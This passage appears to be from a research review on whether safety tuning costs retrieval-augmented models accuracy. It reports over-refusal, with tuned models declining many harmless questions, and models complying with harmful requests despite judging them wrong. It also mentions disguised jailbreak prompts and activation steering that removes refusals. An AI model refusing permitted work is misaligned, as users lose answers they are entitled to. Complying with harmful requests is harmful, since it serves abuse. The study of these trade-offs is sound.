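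Ordinary scores give no credit for a justified abstention. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, built a system for scientific questions that discarded weakly related text and abstained when nothing useful was left. It scored 0.476 for answer relevance, against 0.531 for a simpler version, and they attribute lower scores of this kind to the abstentions. But the test had only 47 questions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

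Unjustified abstentions can be very common. Adlakha and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. Given an irrelevant passage, Llama-2 abstained on 97.8 percent of NQ questions and GPT-3.5 on 98.4 percent. Given the passage with the answer, Llama-2 still abstained on 57.8 percent and GPT-3.5 on 47.4 percent. Both are old models, and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that a high abstention rate on unanswerable questions can come from abstaining too readily on all questions.

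### Why refusals and abstentions are hard to tell apart

Models word refusals and abstentions in much the same way. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, Phi-4 gave both a refusal and an abstention to the same question about car accidents, and both begin "I'm sorry, but I". A program that searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't" would count both as refusals. If safety tuning made a reader model abstain more often, such a program would report a rise in over-refusal.

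Some responses decline both because the model should not answer and because it cannot. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted refusals of both kinds into 16 categories, but gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive. A text-only model asked for a graphic image, for example, has a reason of each kind to decline. In a RAG test, a model might reply that the passages don't mention Booth's hair and that it would rather not discuss him anyway. Labelling refusals is also harder for model graders than checking answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's refusal grader agreed with people on 85 percent of labels, while their accuracy grader agreed on 95 to 96 percent.

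Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety also look similar in a model's internal activations. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set has one prompt that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they computed the average difference between the model's activations on the declined prompts and on the answerable ones, which gives a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity of the two directions, where 1 means identical, peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 in the six models they tested. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports partly shared directions.

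Son and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations for one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Classifiers trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first commits the model to declining, and that later layers determine the reason.

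If Son and colleagues are right, safety tuning might also make a reader model abstain more often, even though the safety training data contains no abstentions. This is an inference, since they used prompts about invented or unsupported things rather than passages that lacked an answer. They did find that models lost general ability and factual accuracy when they learned safety refusals before knowledge refusals, while the opposite order largely preserved both.

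### Splitting accuracy into two parts

Accuracy is the product of how often a reader attempts an answer and how often its attempts are right:

accuracy = share of questions attempted × accuracy among those attempted

If a system gives C correct and W wrong answers to n questions, its accuracy is the share of questions it attempts times the share of those it gets right: C/n = (C + W)/n × C/(C + W). In the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65.0 percent of the questions and got 44.5 percent of those right, which gives an accuracy of 28.9 percent.

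The same fall in accuracy can come from either factor. In this invented example, the passages contain the answer to all 100 questions:

| Reader | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Abstained | Attempted | Accuracy among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 76 | 19 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 80% |
| Tuned model A | 68 | 17 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 80% |
| Tuned model B | 68 | 27 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 72% |

Both tuned models lose 8 points. Model A attempts fewer questions but is as accurate as before on those it attempts, so its developers should try to remove the refusals. They could do this by adding harmless questions about violent subjects, paired with helpful answers, to the tuning data. Model B attempts as many questions as the untuned reader but misreads more passages, and more examples of when not to refuse would not fix that. Its developers might mix ordinary reading questions into the tuning data,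 tune less, or rely more on an external filter for safety. Model B is worse for users because they can see a refusal but may not notice a wrong answer.

The two factors can mislead if the reader refuses questions that are harder or easier than average. Suppose that, of the 10 questions model A refuses, the untuned reader answered 4 correctly and 6 incorrectly. On the 85 questions model A attempts, the untuned reader then answered 72 correctly and model A answered 68. Half of model A's loss therefore comes from new errors, even though its accuracy among attempted questions is still 80 percent. The tester can avoid this mistake by comparing the two readers on the questions that both attempted.

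### Penalising wrong answers

Plain accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike, so it rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability c of being right, the expected score for attempting is

c − p(1 − c)

which is positive only if c is greater than p/(1 + p). With p = 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with p = 9, when it is more than 90 percent sure.

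A penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent of questions correctly and 60.8 percent wrongly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 percent correctly and 36.1 percent wrongly. GPT-4o leads by 9.3 points on accuracy alone. If the score is the percentage correct minus p times the percentage wrong, then at p = 1 GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude scores −7.2. Claude leads at any p above about 0.38. Both models date from 2024, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair in which one model guesses more.

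The scoring rule can likewise change whether safety tuning appears to help or harm. Suppose a third tuned model, C, abstains on 15 more questions than the untuned reader in the table, which got 4 of those right and 11 wrong. Model C then has 72 correct and 8 wrong answers. Its accuracy is 4 points lower than the untuned reader's, so tuning did harm by that measure. With a penalty of p = 1 per wrong answer, model C scores 72 − 8 = 64 and the untuned reader scores 76 − 19 = 57, so tuning helped.

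The right penalty p depends on the harm a wrong answer could do, which is small in a pub quiz but can be dangerous when the question is about a drug dose. A tester could therefore report scores for several values of p. Refusals also need a separate count. If model C had refused those 15 harmless questions because they seemed dangerous, it would still score 64, and a reader who saw only the penalised score would mistake over-refusal for good judgment.

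### Correct answers that the passages don't support

All the scores so far compare an answer with a reference, so they measure correctness. An answer is faithful if the passages support everything it says. If a reader has only the passages about the museum and Booth's family and answers "jet-black" from memory, the answer is correct but unfaithful. If a passage wrongly says that Booth had brown hair and the reader answers "brown", the answer is faithful but incorrect.

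A correct answer can also include information that the passage does not support. When Adlakha and colleagues asked where the band One Direction is from, GPT-3.5 correctly named London, matching the reference answer, but added the Irish town of Mullingar. The addition was true, but the passage did not mention it.

Faithfulness is harder to score than correctness. A simple measure is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the passages. Its rank correlation with human judgments was 0.50 in that study, and GPT-4 as a grader reached only 0.55. A newer method has a language model split the answer into claims and check each against the documents. Michaels and Johnson used this method and found that GPT-5.5's answers scored 0.756 for relevance to the question but only 0.559 for faithfulness. Their system, built on the smaller Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.476 for relevance and 0.784 for faithfulness.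 They used a single model as the grader and had not checked its scores against human judgments, so the exact values are uncertain.

Safety tuning could make a reader worse at using passages, and the reader could make up for it by answering from memory. Accuracy on NQ might then barely change, because the answers come from Wikipedia, which most models were trained on. A tester can detect this by editing the passage to say that Booth's hair was auburn. The reader will then answer "auburn" if it relies on the passage and "jet-black" if it relies on memory.

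## The view that accuracy survives safety tuning

The most direct evidence that accuracy survives safety tuning is the retrieval test that In and colleagues ran on their ALTTRAIN method and two rival methods. SafeSearch and COMPASS, two projects that train a model for safety and question answering together, also support this view.

### How ALTTRAIN works

Work by In and colleagues began with a puzzle: large reasoning models could identify harmful requests almost perfectly when asked, yet they fulfilled most of them. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote in its reasoning that a sexist email about a colleague would be unethical and illegal, then produced the email because the user had requested it.

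They blame the order in which these models reason. Training on mathematics and code teaches a model to restate a problem and then solve it, without deciding whether it should. ALTTRAIN adds that decision by placing a one-sentence verdict after the restated problem in its training examples. For the Booth question, the reasoning might open with "Okay, so I need to find the colour of Booth's hair. I think this instruction is not harmful," and then turn to the passages.

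In and colleagues assembled the 1,000 examples largely from existing text. The restatement is the first sentence of DeepSeek R1's existing reasoning for each SafeChain query, and GPT-4o wrote the verdict. Because R1's first sentence is kept, the tuned model starts its reasoning as it did before tuning.

The tuning also leaves the original parameters alone. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction to each large matrix of parameters W:

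W′ = W + BA

W stays frozen, and training changes only B and A, two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. In and colleagues set the rank, which is the width of B and the height of A, to 16. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, B and A together have 131,072 entries, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. One might expect a correction this limited to leave most abilities intact, although it is clearly large enough to change how the model handles harmful requests.

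### The rival methods

*SafeChain* (2025) tested large reasoning models on harmful prompts and found that long reasoning does not necessarily make them safer. It then introduced a training dataset intended to make the models safer while preserving their reasoning. The full dataset has about 40,000 examples, and In and colleagues also used a sample of 1,000. The examples have no separate verdict step.

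*STAR-1* (2025) uses about 1,000 examples, like ALTTRAIN, but selects them for quality and diversity instead of sampling at random. The examples train the model to reason about written safety policies before it responds.

The three methods differ greatly in how much safer they make a model. In and colleagues measured this with six sets of harmful prompts, some disguised to get past a model's safety training. On average across five R1 models, the untuned versions gave harmful responses to 79 percent of the prompts. The figure was 68 percent after tuning on the full SafeChain dataset, 71 percent with the smaller sample, 20 percent with STAR-1 and 7 percent with ALTTRAIN. SafeChain changed the models' behaviour only a little, so its results on harmless questions are weak evidence about safety tuning that works, and STAR-1 and ALTTRAIN are much better tests.

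### The retrieval test

Every reader tested by In and colleagues received the same 100 questions from NQ, with the top five passages for each. Five of the seven untuned readers are "distilled" R1 models, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of the full R1. The other two, S1-3B and S1-14B, are open reasoning models from a different project. All the readers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and answered each question once, with a limit of 4,000 tokens.

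No method reduced the reported average accuracy, which was 71.7 percent for the untuned readers, 73.9 percent with SafeChain, 72.3 percent with STAR-1 and 72.0 percent with ALTTRAIN. With 100 questions, one percentage point is one question. The appendix gives the scores for each model.

| Reader | Untuned | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ALTTRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 54 | 53 | 54 | 48 |
| R1-7B | 73 | 71 | 71 | 73 |
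| R1-8B | 76 | 76 | 74 | 76 |
| R1-14B | 80 | 80 | 81 | 79 |
| R1-32B | 79 | 83 | 83 | 82 |
| S1-3B | 66 | 71 | not tested | 68 |
| S1-14B | 74 | 83 | not tested | 78 |
| Average of all seven | 71.7 | 73.9 | – | 72.0 |
| Average of the five R1 models | 72.4 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 71.6 |

The reported averages aren't quite comparable, because the STAR-1 figure covers only the five R1 models. In and colleagues used the tuned models that STAR-1's developers had released, and they list none based on S1. The five STAR-1 scores average 72.6 percent, not the reported 72.3.

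On the five R1 models alone, the untuned readers got 362 of 500 answers right, SafeChain and STAR-1 got 363 each (0.2 points higher), and ALTTRAIN got 358 (0.8 points lower). These changes are all tiny, but ALTTRAIN now shows a loss instead of a gain.

That loss comes entirely from the smallest model. R1-1.5B answered six fewer questions correctly after ALTTRAIN, and in a separate test the tuned model refused most of the harmless requests. The four larger R1 models average 77.0 percent untuned and 77.5 percent with ALTTRAIN. A defender of this view could reasonably argue that a 1.5-billion-parameter model is too weak to judge harm reliably and that the problem disappears at the sizes people use for RAG, though one model is little evidence for a claim about size.

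Of SafeChain's 15 extra correct answers over the untuned readers, 14 come from the two S1 models. The untuned S1 models may often have failed to give a usable answer, for instance because they reached the token limit while still reasoning, in which case any further tuning on tidy examples would have helped. This is more plausible than the safety examples having taught them to read better, and it fits their results on another task. In and colleagues also had the models summarise 100 news articles and scored the summaries by word overlap with reference summaries. The untuned S1 models scored 7.5 and 10.1, far below R1 models of similar size, and SafeChain raised their scores to 12.5 and 14.9.

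If that is right, better-formed answers could be masking some damage to reading in the S1 results, so the R1 models are the cleaner comparison. Their summaries did not get worse either. The average score was 13.7 without safety tuning, 13.9 with SafeChain, 14.0 with ALTTRAIN and 14.4 with STAR-1. Summarising resembles RAG in that the model has to work from a text in the prompt.

The results for the rival methods deserve particular weight. Researchers have an interest in showing that their own safety method does no damage, but In and colleagues had no such interest in STAR-1. They still found that it left the average on NQ unchanged and cut harmful responses by about three quarters.

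The retrieval test by In and colleagues has two gaps. They report "answer accuracy" without naming the scoring method, and the choice of method could change the scores by more than the differences in the table. They also left out DirectRefusal, the safety-tuning method that did the most damage to mathematics and coding in their other tests. The retrieval test therefore covers only methods that already looked fairly harmless, and DirectRefusal might have reduced accuracy here too.

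### SafeSearch: safety and question answering in one training run

ALTTRAIN adds safety to a finished model. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) instead trained one model on factual questions and harmful prompts shuffled together, because earlier work had found that adding safety afterwards often makes a model less capable.

The model is a search agent, which writes its own search queries and can search again after seeing the results. It could search up to three times per question, and each search used BM25 to retrieve three Wikipedia passages. The training data comprised 79,168 factual questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA and 12,204 harmful prompts (about 13 percent of the total). HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph.

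Training was by reinforcement learning, with a different reward for each kind of prompt. For a factual question, the agent gets 1 point if its answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and loses 0.1 for a badly formatted response. For a harmful prompt, a well-formatted response gets

reward = 0.5 × [ s + 0.01 × Σ 0.9^(t−1) · vₜ ]

Here s is the score for the final response and vₜ is the score for the t-th search query, both assigned by a language model judge. An unsafe response gets s = −1.5. A safe one gets between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it is, so a bare refusal scores lower than one that also offers a safe alternative. Each safe query gets vₜ = 1 and each unsafe query gets vₜ = −3.5.

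Suppose a user asks how to write a phishing email. The agent first runs a safe search for ways to recognise phishing, then an unsafe one for phishing templates. It then gives safe advice, which the judge rates 3 for helpfulness. The queries contribute 0.01 × (1 − 0.9 × 3.5) = −0.02, and the total reward is 0.5 × (3 − 0.02) = 1.49. The penalty is small, but training applies it where the agent wrote the query, so it discourages that step.

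Zhan and colleagues compared the resulting agent with one trained from the same starting model on the same factual questions, but without the harmful prompts. This isolates the effect of adding safety training, although it isn't a before-and-after test. The starting models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 3 and 7 billion parameters, may already have had some safety tuning from their developer. The tests used 500 questions from TriviaQA, 500 from HotpotQA and all 125 from Bamboogle, whose questions Google's search engine had failed to answer correctly. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, and the scores are exact-match percentages averaged over three runs.

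| Agent | Training data | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | questions only | 49.5 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
| 3B, PPO | questions and safety | 49.0 | 33.4 | 29.9 |
| 7B, PPO | questions only | 54.9 | 38.3 | 38.7 |
| 7B, PPO | questions and safety | 54.9 | 39.8 | 40.8 |
| 7B, GRPO | questions only | 54.7 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| 7B, GRPO | questions and safety | 53.7 | 40.1 | 42.1 |

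Across the nine comparisons, safety training raised the exact-match score five times, lowered it three times, by at most 1.3 points, and left it unchanged once. Exact match is a fairer measure here than in most tests because the reward trained both agents to give short answers in the same form as the reference answers.

The safety training also greatly reduced harmful output, though the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. On a benchmark of 919 harmful prompts, the 7B agent trained with PPO on questions alone gave harmful output in 32.4 percent of cases. The rate for the safety-trained agent was 2.2 percent in the preprint but 6.7 percent in the conference version (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026). The agent's question-answering scores are identical in both versions. It is unclear why the harmful-output figure changed and these scores did not.

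After safety training, the share of responses to those 919 harmful prompts that involved a search fell from 72.8 to 21.8 percent, but the agent evidently didn't become much less likely to search on trivia questions. Without search, the 7B starting model scored only 39.2 percent on TriviaQA and 19.7 percent on HotpotQA, so an agent that had mostly stopped searching would probably have scored well below 54.9 and 39.8 percent.

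But the design of the safety reward may matter. Zhan and colleagues also trained a version of the agent with a reward only for safe final responses, ignoring both helpfulness and the queries. It still scored 54.6 percent on TriviaQA, but it scored lower than the agent trained on questions alone on HotpotQA (37.0 percent against 38.3) and Bamboogle (32.3 percent against 38.7). The Bamboogle gap is about eight of the 125 questions in each run. This reward encourages blunt refusals because a refusal gets the same reward as a helpful safe reply. If the gap is real, safety training also needs to reward helpfulness to preserve accuracy.

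### COMPASS: correcting single steps

In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on far less data, about 8,000 factual questions and 2,000 harmful prompts. They were concerned that an agent can break a harmful request into searches that each look harmless.

To find such cases, they had an agent explore many sequences of searches for each harmful prompt, while another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the risk of each step. In the sequences that ended in a harmful answer, they picked out the first risky step, the step after it and the final answer. The starting model then wrote a safer replacement for each. For example, for a prompt that asked for a statement demeaning homeless people, it replaced a risky search for common stereotypes about homelessness with a search for the main causes of homelessness.

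Each pair of steps became a training example for direct preference optimisation, with the replacement as the preferred response and the risky step as the rejected one. Before this stage, the agent learned the format for searching and answering through supervised training. Both stages used four factual examples for every safety example, so that the agent kept practising ordinary questions.

Shen and colleagues compared COMPASS with two other agents trained from the same models. One was trained with Search-R1, an existing method that rewards only correct answers. Zhan and colleagues had used the same method for their agent without safety training. The other was trained with SafeSearch, which Shen and colleagues reran themselves. The last column of the table pools the 1,125 test questions so that each counts equally.

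| Starting model | Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 (no safety data) | 48.4 | 29.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeSearch | 45.0 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | COMPASS | 45.4 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search-R1 (no safety data) | 44.0 | 23.8 | 25.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeSearch | 51.8 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 34.4 |
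| Llama-3.1-8B | COMPASS | 43.2 | 31.8 | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Shen and colleagues average the scores from the three test sets and report that COMPASS beats Search-R1 with Qwen, by 35.3 to 34.1 percent. That average gives the 125 Bamboogle questions as much weight as the 500 from TriviaQA. When every question counts equally, Search-R1 is ahead by 0.8 points. With Llama, COMPASS leads by either calculation.

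COMPASS shows that a much safer agent can be roughly as accurate as one trained for accuracy alone. On Qwen, the average rate of harmful responses over three sets of prompts was 18.0 percent for COMPASS and 57.8 percent for Search-R1. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because Shen and colleagues did not train a version without the safety data, and Search-R1 also differs from COMPASS in its algorithm, its questions and the number of searches it allows (three, against six for COMPASS). COMPASS might have been even more accurate without the safety examples.

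The rerun of SafeSearch is more informative on this point because a separate group ran it, using the same factual questions, search settings and training settings as Search-R1. With Qwen, the safety-trained agent scored 3.4 points lower on TriviaQA, where Zhan and colleagues had found no difference, and about the same on HotpotQA and Bamboogle. With Llama, it scored 7.8 points higher on TriviaQA but 3.6 lower on HotpotQA and 4.0 lower on Bamboogle. Differences this large in both directions look more like variation between training runs than a consistent effect of safety data. They also suggest that the closely matching scores in the original paper were partly luck.

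Shen and colleagues did find a loss of accuracy with a simpler method. When they used only supervised training on the safe examples, again mixed with factual ones, Qwen scored 32.6 percent on TriviaQA, against 38.2 percent for the same model used as an agent without further training. The supervised version was the safest on two of the three sets of harmful prompts, and they attribute its lower score to its conservative style of response. But without a supervised version trained on factual examples alone, there is no way to tell how much of the loss came from the safety examples and how much from the supervised training itself.

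### Why a loss would be surprising

The case for this view also rests on an argument about how safety tuning works. The change in accuracy can be split in two:

Δ = −f · a + (1 − f) · d

Here f is the share of harmless questions that the tuned reader newly declines, a is the untuned reader's accuracy on those questions, and d is the change in accuracy on the rest. If tuning made a reader decline 2 percent of the questions, and the untuned reader got 80 percent of those right, refusals would lower accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Anyone who expects no loss has to believe that both f and d are close to zero.

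We can expect a small f because safety tuning trains the model to refuse when a request is harmful, and a question about an Olympic medal table or a 1961 film isn't harmful. ALTTRAIN makes this condition explicit by having the model state its verdict on the request. The models could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones before tuning, so the tuning only has to connect that ability to the decision whether to refuse. Tuned models can still make mistakes. After ALTTRAIN, R1-7B refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. But trivia and search queries rarely contain harmless phrases that sound dangerous.

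The reason to expect a small d is that the answer is usually in the passages. Even if tuning had erased Booth's hair colour from the model's memory, the model could still copy "jet-black" from the page. Reading a short fact from a paragraph is also one of the easier tasks for a language model, as the high scores with oracle passages in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test suggest.

The S1 results from In and colleagues offer some support for this second point. The models also answered 335 Chinese exam questions without passages. S1-14B fell from 81.5 to 74.0 percent on these questions after ALTTRAIN, and S1-3B fell from 64.8 to 56.4 percent after SafeChain, while both models' scores rose on NQ, where they had passages. This suggests that tuning can impair a model's recall without impairing its ability to answer from passages. The comparison is loose because the exam questions also differ from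 NQ in language and difficulty, and the five R1 models showed no such pattern with ALTTRAIN.

Both parts of the argument assume favourable conditions. When retrieval misses the answer, the reader model must rely on its memory, and any damage to that memory can lower the score. The ALTTRAIN examples are requests without accompanying passages, so they don't teach a model how to judge a harmless question that comes with five paragraphs about an assassination.

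## The view that safety tuning costs answers through refusals

On this view, safety tuning does not impair the reader's ability to read passages, but it can make the reader refuse to give an answer it is able to find. Safety tuning trains a model to refuse requests that look harmful, and retrieval adds new reasons to refuse because the reader receives the question and the passages as one text. The Booth question asks only about hair, but the passages retrieved for it may describe a murder plot, and the reader may refuse because of the plot.

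The accuracy lost in this way is roughly

loss = p · r · a

where p is the share of harmless questions whose passages contain harmful-looking text, r is the share of those questions that the tuned reader refuses because of that text, and a is the untuned reader's accuracy on them. (The product p · r is the share of questions newly declined, which the earlier formula called f.) If 10 percent of questions came with such passages, and the reader refused a fifth of those and would have got 80 percent of them right, it would lose 1.6 percentage points. The view needs both p and r to be fairly large. There is good evidence that r can be large for some models, but little that p is.

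### RAGREFUSE

Maskey and colleagues built the RAGREFUSE benchmark to find out when harmful passages cause refusals. Its 2,970 items cover six domains: medical, chemical, cybersecurity, legal, financial and "other". They took harmful requests and responses from existing datasets, then had a language model write harmless questions with step-by-step answers in the same domains. One harmless question is about how to choose a solvent for an organic reaction.

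Each item combines a harmless or harmful question with 3, 5 or 7 passages. Maskey and colleagues chose the passages by their similarity to the question, but fixed the mixture of benign and harmful ones in advance. They used 15 mixtures, five for each number of passages, and each mixture has 198 items. In one item, a question about evaluating chest pain comes with two ordinary medical passages and a third that offers a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

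They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-7B on 495 of the items. A language model judge classified each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, which offers something else instead of an answer. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 percent of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 percent.

Llama refused about twice as often when one of three passages was harmful as when all three were benign, and its refusal rate kept rising as the number of harmful passages grew. Going from three passages to seven with the same kind of mixture added about 20 to 25 percent more refusals. Llama refused most often on chemical questions, followed by medical and legal ones, and least often on cybersecurity and "other". Qwen's few refusals were mostly on financial questions.

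A difference in how the two developers tuned their models seems a more likely explanation for Qwen's low rate than the one Maskey and colleagues give. They attribute it to Qwen being a reasoning model that reflects before it answers, but Qwen1.5-7B is an ordinary chat model from early 2024. Whatever the cause, r varies greatly between two models of about the same size.

They also found that they could remove most of the refusals without retraining. They averaged Llama's internal activations over harmless questions it answered, subtracted the average over harmless questions it refused because of harmful passages, and added the difference to its activations while it generated responses. Llama's over-refusal rate fell from 53.4 to 4.3 percent, and Qwen's fell to zero. They chose the method's settings on part of the test set, so the exact figures may be too favorable. Still, such a large drop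 from a small change suggests that Llama had mostly been able to respond but declined to.

### Problems with the 53.4 percent

RAGREFUSE doesn't measure accuracy. The judge is instructed to count any attempt as a direct answer, however inaccurate or irrelevant. A reader model that answered every question incorrectly would have an over-refusal rate of zero, so the benchmark can't show how many refused questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly, or how many of the steered model's new answers were right.

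Some of the refusals are probably abstentions. The prompt restricts the reader to the passages, and the judge's instructions list "I don't have" and "It is not possible" among the typical openings of a refusal. In 3 of the 15 mixtures every passage is harmful, so the reader may have no information to answer a harmless question about solvents, and declining would be correct. Each added harmful passage also replaces a benign one, which leaves less useful information, so a careful reader would decline more often even without safety tuning.

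A better control would replace the harmful passages with harmless ones on an unrelated subject. If the reader declined just as often, the cause would be missing information. It is harder to explain by missing information why refusals double with a single harmful passage, because two benign passages remain.

Maskey and colleagues also tested both models as released, with no untuned model for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of safety tuning from that of the rest of the training. Safety tuning very likely contributed to Llama's refusals, but how much is unknown.

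The reported rates also don't fit the reported number of harmless questions. The paper reports 263 harmless questions and 232 harmful ones, but no whole number of refusals out of 263 gives 53.4 percent, whereas 124 out of 232 does. The other rates fit 232 as well. Most likely, the paper swapped the two counts. If the rates instead came from the harmful questions, they wouldn't measure over-refusal.

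Even if the 53.4 percent figure is accurate, it applies to passages that the testers planted. Twelve of the 15 mixtures contain at least one harmful passage, so p is 80 percent by design. An ordinary search for an ordinary question should return far fewer harmful passages.

### Ordinary questions with ordinary passages

An and colleagues tested conditions much closer to normal use by giving eleven models 445 harmless questions drawn from a random tenth of NQ. The retrieved passages always contained the reference answer, so a model should almost never need to decline. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column is accuracy divided by the share of questions attempted.

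| Model | Accuracy | Declined | Accuracy among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 42.5% | 22.2% | 54.6% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 63.6% | 0.9% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.2% | 1.1% | 65.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.8% | 0.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 4.5% | 74.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 4.7% | 76.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% | 3.8% | 80.9% |

Ten of the eleven models declined fewer than 5 percent of the questions. Llama-3-8B is closely related to the model that refused more than half of the harmless questions in RAGREFUSE, but it declined only about 5 of the 445 questions here. Even if all of these were refusals caused by alarming passages, p · r would be 1.1 percent.

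The exception is Gemma-7B, which declined 22.2 percent of the questions, or about 99. These refusals explain only part of its low accuracy, because Gemma also did worse than the other models on the questions it answered. It got 189 of the other 346 right, or about 55 percent, while the other ten models got 64 to 81 percent of their attempts right. Even if it had answered all 99 declined questions correctly, its accuracy would have been 64.7 percent, barely above that of the weakest other model.

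An and colleagues conclude that Gemma's refusals came from weak extraction. Many of them were abstentions. Safety tuning might still have contributed if refusals and abstentions share a mechanism, as Son and colleagues propose, but checking whether it did would require an untuned Gemma.

The other models' declined questions also look more like abstentions. When An and colleagues supplied random passages instead, the five models that had declined more than 1 percent of the original questions answered 0.3 to 6.7 percent correctly from memory. The six models that had declined fewer questions answered 8.6 to 28.8 percent correctly. The models that declined more therefore relied less on memory, as one would expect if they declined because they couldn't find the answer in the passages.

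In this test, a model's safety seems unrelated to how often it declines harmless questions. Without retrieval, Zephyr-Beta, which An and colleagues describe as a version of Mistral with the alignment removed, gave unsafe responses to 38.5 percent of their harmful questions, compared with 0.3 percent for Llama-2-7B. Yet Llama-2-7B declined the harmless questions slightly less often than Zephyr. These are different models with different training, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no sign that reliably refusing harmful requests requires a model to refuse ordinary search queries too.

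### How often retrieval finds harmful text

An and colleagues also estimated how often Wikipedia supplies harmful passages, though only for harmful questions. They counted a set of five passages as unsafe only if two language models both found a harmful answer to the question in at least one passage. They then removed false positives by hand, which left 5.3 percent of the sets counted as unsafe. Most of these were about malware, where an article on a famous virus can help someone who asks how to write one.

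For harmless questions, the share should be lower still. A retriever selects passages that resemble the question, and few dangerous passages resemble a question about an Olympic medal table. But the definition of "unsafe" was narrow. One harmful request asked for a guide to evading police in a high-speed chase, and the passages retrieved for it included an account of a bank robber who fired a shotgun at an officer. That set counted as safe because it didn't tell the user how to escape. Passages that merely describe violence, like those about Booth, must be considerably more common than 5.3 percent, though they are probably less likely to cause a refusal than instructions for a crime.

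The two studies together give a rough estimate of the possible loss. If p is 5.3 percent, the reader refuses at the RAGREFUSE rate of 53.4 percent, and a is 70 percent, the loss is 0.053 × 0.534 × 0.7, or about 2 percentage points. This is probably too high for ordinary questions on Wikipedia, because the RAGREFUSE rate includes abstentions and comes from prompts with up to seven harmful passages. Llama-3-8B declined 1.1 percent of questions, which also suggests a smaller loss.

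The estimated loss would be much larger for some specialised collections. If the system retrieved passages on toxic or explosive substances for half of a chemical company's questions, the same calculation would give a loss of about 19 points. None of these studies measured such a system, but this view is most plausible there, especially as Llama refused chemical questions more often than any others.

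Other results from An and colleagues suggest that harmful passages don't generally make models refuse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to harmful questions 7.9 percent of the time when the passages were safe and 31.5 percent of the time when they were unsafe. All eleven models became less safe when given unsafe passages. Adding more passages also tended to make models answer more of the harmful questions, while in RAGREFUSE it made Llama refuse more of the harmless ones.

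An and colleagues suspect that relevant passages make a model treat the subject as acceptable, and that safety training carries over poorly to RAG prompts. Their results and those from RAGREFUSE can both be right, because an unsafe passage can contain the answer to a harmful question, which makes complying easier, whereas the harmful passages in RAGREFUSE did not help answer the harmless questions. But anyone who expects alarming passages to cause refusals has to explain why the same kind of text so often made models more likely to comply.

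### Alarming questions without alarming passages

The clearest evidence that safety tuning causes over-refusal comes from In and colleagues, who tested the same models before and after tuning. They used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as questions about "killing" a computer program. The table shows the percentage of these 250 prompts that each model refused. The SafeChain column is for the full dataset.

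| Model | Untuned | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ALTTRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 2.0 | 0.4 | 64.0 | 69.6 |
| R1-7B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| R1-8B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 21.2 | 14.0 |
| R1-14B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| R1-32B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 11.2 |

The two methods that made the models much safer also made them refuse many harmless prompts. SafeChain had neither effect. After ALTTRAIN, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 79 of 250 harmless prompts, up from none. Its refusal rate stayed high when In and colleagues repeated the test five times with random variation in the model's output, averaging 27.2 percent. Larger models generally refused less, but the largest still refused about one prompt in ten.

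Yet the 7-billion-parameter model answered 73 percent of the NQ questions correctly both before and after ALTTRAIN. After STAR-1 tuning, the smallest model refused 64 percent of the XSTest prompts, but its NQ score stayed at 54 percent. A model can evidently refuse many alarming prompts and still answer search queries as accurately as before.

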